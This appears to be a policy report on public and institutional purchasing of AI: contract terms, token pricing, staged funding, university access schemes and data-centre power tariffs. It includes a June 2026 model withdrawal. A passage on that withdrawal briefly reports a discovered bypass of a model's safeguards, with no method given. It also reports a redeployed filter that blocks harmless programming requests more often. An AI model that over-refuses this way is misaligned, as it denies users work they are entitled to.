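The memo has large gaps. Many of its provisions apply only where practicable. It covers contracts whose bidding began at least 180 days after April 3, 2025, and older contracts only when the agency renews or extends them. An agency that signed a five-year contract in early 2025 could therefore wait until 2030 for the protections if it doesn't renew or extend the contract sooner. The memo also excludes national security systems and ordinary commercial products that contain some AI, such as word processors.

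The main audit so far can't show whether the memo works, because it covers contracts and agreements signed before the memo existed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies in depth, and the agencies had signed all 44 of the contracts and agreements involved by February 2025. GAO found that officials had trouble understanding what AI would cost and getting access to technical experts. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, because its policies didn't require it. An agency that negotiated good terms for testing or data rights therefore had no regular way to pass them on. All four agreed to change their policies.

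#### From one dollar to payment by use

The first government-wide AI deals cost agencies almost nothing. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic charged $1 per user until the end of October 2026, while Google was charging 47 cents per agency. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, has begun to replace these offers with charges based on use. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies now also have to pay for the government's shared AI platform.

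Under the new deals, agencies pay for *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GSA announced a 50% discount from OpenAI for 27 months from October 1, 2026, with no minimum order. Anthropic followed with a 40% discount, also with no minimum. If an agency expects too much of AI, it can buy fewer tokens, and the supplier loses the revenue.

The agency now bears the risk that its staff will use more AI than it forecast. Suppose the price of a token halves in a year but staff use three times as many. The agency's bill rises by half, even though it forecast the price correctly. Wilkinson cites warnings from two research firms that such bills are hard to predict, partly because a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. Agencies had similar trouble with cloud computing, which they also buy by use. In a June 2026 GAO audit, 17 of 24 agencies said controlling cloud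 costs required changes in how they managed their technology. An agency can set spending limits for each office, but it then has to decide whose work stops when the money runs out.

GSA argues that the cheap trials let agencies try AI before committing to a long purchase. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argues that the trials have already taken away the government's bargaining power, FedScoop reports. Both could be right, because a trial is a cheap way to learn only if the agency can still do without the product when the price goes up.

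GSA credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion, but its announcement doesn't include the calculation. A low price alone isn't evidence that the tools improved anyone's work.

#### Faster security approval

Before an agency uses a cloud service, officials have to check that it is secure, which can take longer than the purchase. In March 2025 FedRAMP, the federal programme for these checks, announced a faster process called 20x, which relies more on automated tests and less on long written documents. Since August 2025 FedRAMP has also given priority to AI services. It approved more than twice as many cloud services in fiscal year 2025 as in the year before, though most went through the older process.

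More approvals mean shorter waits, but not necessarily safer services. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) reports that the small office responsible for the checks was an early target of the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The company that sells a service also pays the outside assessors who examine it. To find out whether faster approval is good enough, someone would have to compare security failures among services approved through the faster and slower processes.

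### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

An institution can forecast AI progress correctly and still lose access to the AI it relies on. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

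According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the government ordered the restrictions after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for selected US organisations.

Customers got back a slightly different product. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work, and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Customers on several subscription plans could use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly allowance until July 7, and had to buy credits for it after that. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. An institution that had tested Fable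 5 in its first three days would have had to test it again.

#### What it means for a contract tied to one model

Suppose the tax agency had built its system around Fable 5 and received 1,000 letters a day. The models were unavailable for 12 weekdays, so 12,000 letters would have piled up. If the agency had kept an older model ready that could handle 80% of them, only 2,400 would have been left for the clerks.

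Having the older model ready takes work beforehand. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find every internal tool that could call the withdrawn models, including any that switched to the newest model automatically. It also warned them to check a substitute against their data rules, testing procedures and promises to their own customers before moving work to it. An agency that starts these checks on the day of the withdrawal may not finish them before the withdrawn model returns.

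The contract should therefore specify the work to be done and list substitutes that have already passed the agency's tests. It should also let the agency stop paying for a model it can't use. The portability terms in M-25-22 help by guaranteeing that the agency can take its data elsewhere, but they don't guarantee that it will find a good enough substitute.

A second supplier may not be enough either. In the last week of June, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved, and OpenAI did so. For several days, customers might have been unable to get the newest model from either company. An older model from the same supplier would have been a better backup than the newest model from its rival.

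The withdrawal began three days after release and ended on day 22. A customer that always waited a month before relying on a new model would have avoided it entirely, but would have used a slightly weaker model for that month. The Department of War's deadline leaves no room for such a wait. One case can't show how often models will disappear. Greenberg Traurig called this one the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, so institutions had no earlier cases to plan from.

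### Funding in stages in the UK

The UK's June 2025 spending review set departments' budgets for day-to-day spending up to 2028–29 and for investment up to 2029–30. The government now intends to hold a review every two years, so it can change the budgets for later years before those years start.

The UK government wants to pay for AI in stages. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which it published in January 2025, recommends that officials approve small sums for pilots quickly and with few controls, and add stricter checks only as the sums grow. The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, helps by letting departments design competitions with several rounds.

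Releasing money in stages mainly guards against over-extrapolating AI progress. A department that expects to spend £10 million on an AI system might first release £500,000 for a pilot, so that it loses only 5% of the money if the pilot fails. But each stage needs another approval. Two approvals of three months each would add six months to the lead time, during which AI time horizons would grow by about 80% at METR's long-run pace. The department would then be expanding a system that it tested with much weaker models, unless it let the supplier update them.

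Governments have found it easier to start AI pilots than to learn from them. In March 2025 the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the government had no systematic way to collect lessons from its AI pilots, and few examples of successful large-scale use. A year later the US Government Accountability Office found much the same weakness in the United States.

The results of a pilot can also depend on what the department measures. In late 2024, 20,000 UK officials tried Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot over the same months. Its staff also reported saving time on some tasks, but the evaluators found no robust evidence that this made them more productive. A department deciding whether to release the next stage of funding might therefore have reached a different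 decision depending on which result it used. Both results are for 2024 products, so they are weak evidence of what a department could gain from the models of late 2026.

### How universities spread their bets

Universities have tried several ways to give many people access to AI without committing permanently to one product. In early 2025, California State University agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million over 18 months for access for more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff, or about $22 per person a year. The price was fixed regardless of use, so the university knew the total in advance but also paid for people who never opened the service. Because the contract lasted only 18 months, the university could reconsider fairly soon.

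Harvard built the AI Sandbox, a website that gives its members access to models from several companies. When a better or cheaper model comes out, the university can add it without retraining everyone or signing up each department separately. It still has to maintain the website, negotiate with every supplier and limit the use of expensive models.

The University of California San Diego runs its assistant, TritonGPT, on computers at its own supercomputer centre, using models with downloadable weights. A supplier can't switch off a model the university has downloaded, and the cost per question doesn't change when a company changes its prices. But the university's hardware could sit idle if students prefer other tools.

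The withdrawal of June 2026 showed why a university might want a mixture. A rule based on nationality is especially hard for an institution with many foreign students and researchers, who may share a laboratory and its software with American colleagues. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a US university might have kept Fable 5 for some members of a research group and lost it for others. A model on the university's own computers could have let the group keep working together, though with less capable AI.

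Universities usually report how many people have access to these projects or how many log in. Those figures help in negotiating the next contract, but to find out whether a shared website saves money, a university would have to compare the full cost, including its own staff, with what separate contracts would have cost.

### Data centres and the power grid

Utilities have to plan power lines and power stations years ahead, and they rely on customers' estimates of how much power they will want. A company planning one data centre may ask several utilities for a connection and then choose the fastest, so at most one of them will supply the power.

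In January 2025 PJM, which runs the grid across all or part of 13 eastern states, forecast that its summer peak would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of them. AEP Ohio, just one of the region's utilities, had data-centre requests for about 30 gigawatts. A utility would build far too much capacity if it tried to meet every request, but could leave real customers without power if it dismissed them all.

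#### Paying for reserved power

In July 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a *tariff*, or set of charges and conditions, for large data centres supplied by AEP Ohio. A new data centre that asks for more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. This applies for up to 12 years, including four years in which it can build up to its full demand. The owner must also show that it can afford the commitment, and must pay a fee if it leaves early.

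Suppose a company reserves 100 megawatts but uses only 40 because demand for AI is lower than expected. It must still pay for a minimum of 85 megawatts. Without that minimum, other customers would have to cover most of the cost of the unused lines.

After the change, AEP Ohio's list fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. This is one of the few measured results of any practice described here, and it suggests that many companies had asked for power they were not willing to pay for. But some may have had serious plans and moved them to states with easier terms, so the fall doesn't show that all 17 gigawatts that left the list were speculative. It also doesn't show how much power the remaining projects will use, which will take years to find out.

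Texas addressed the same problem partly through a 2025 law that requires large new electricity users to disclose whether they are making a similar request elsewhere in the state. This should reduce double counting within Texas, but a company can still request power in Texas and Ohio at the same time.

#### What the minimum payment leaves out

Even a long contract covers only part of an asset's life. If a utility spreads the cost of new lines evenly over 40 years, a data centre that pays its full share for 12 years covers 30% of it. If it pays only the 85% minimum, it covers about 26%, and less if it starts small. If it then closes and nobody else needs the lines, the remaining customers pay most of the cost.

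AEP Ohio's tariff also concerns the wires, since the company doesn't own the power stations that supply its customers. Virginia's regulator went further in November 2025, approving rules for the largest customers of Dominion Energy, which does own power stations. From 2027, new customers of 25 megawatts or more must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60% of the generation capacity.

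The lower figure makes some sense because a power station can serve other customers if a data centre closes, while a line to an empty building is of little use to anyone. But this only helps if other customers need the power, and in Washington State in the 1970s they didn't. If AI growth slowed everywhere, many data centres could cut their demand in the same few years.

### Who would bear the loss

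A slowdown in AI progress would hurt different people under each of these arrangements.

| Practice | Who loses first if growth slows | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly model updates in US defence | Taxpayers, mainly through spending on computing | The department pays for capacity it doesn't need |
| US civil contracts with payment by use | The AI supplier | The supplier raises prices when the discount ends |
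| Staged funding in the UK | The department, up to the cost of the current stage | Officials approve the next stage on weak evidence |
| A university's fixed subscription | The university, until the contract ends | Staff come to depend on one product |
| A university's own AI computers | The university | The hardware loses value before people use it |
| Minimum payments for data centres | The data-centre owner, up to the minimum | The owner goes bankrupt or the contract ends too soon |

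Suppliers may charge more per token to take on this risk if they can't count on a minimum order. Data-centre owners that have to pay for unused power may build elsewhere or pass the cost on to their customers. A public body that buys from them could then pay for the idle capacity indirectly.

Paying by use protects an agency from buying too much, but when growth is fast, its costs rise with every new task that AI can do. With a fixed subscription, the agency risks buying too much, but the supplier has to serve any extra demand at no extra charge until the contract ends. An agency that is unsure about growth could pay by use during a pilot, then negotiate a spending cap once it knows roughly how much its staff will use.

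The payment terms determine who pays for a utility's spare capacity, but they don't add capacity when demand exceeds the forecast. A minimum payment of 85% gives data-centre owners a reason to reserve cautiously. If AI use then grows faster than they expected, the utility will have built too little, and its customers will have to wait years for the next line or power station.
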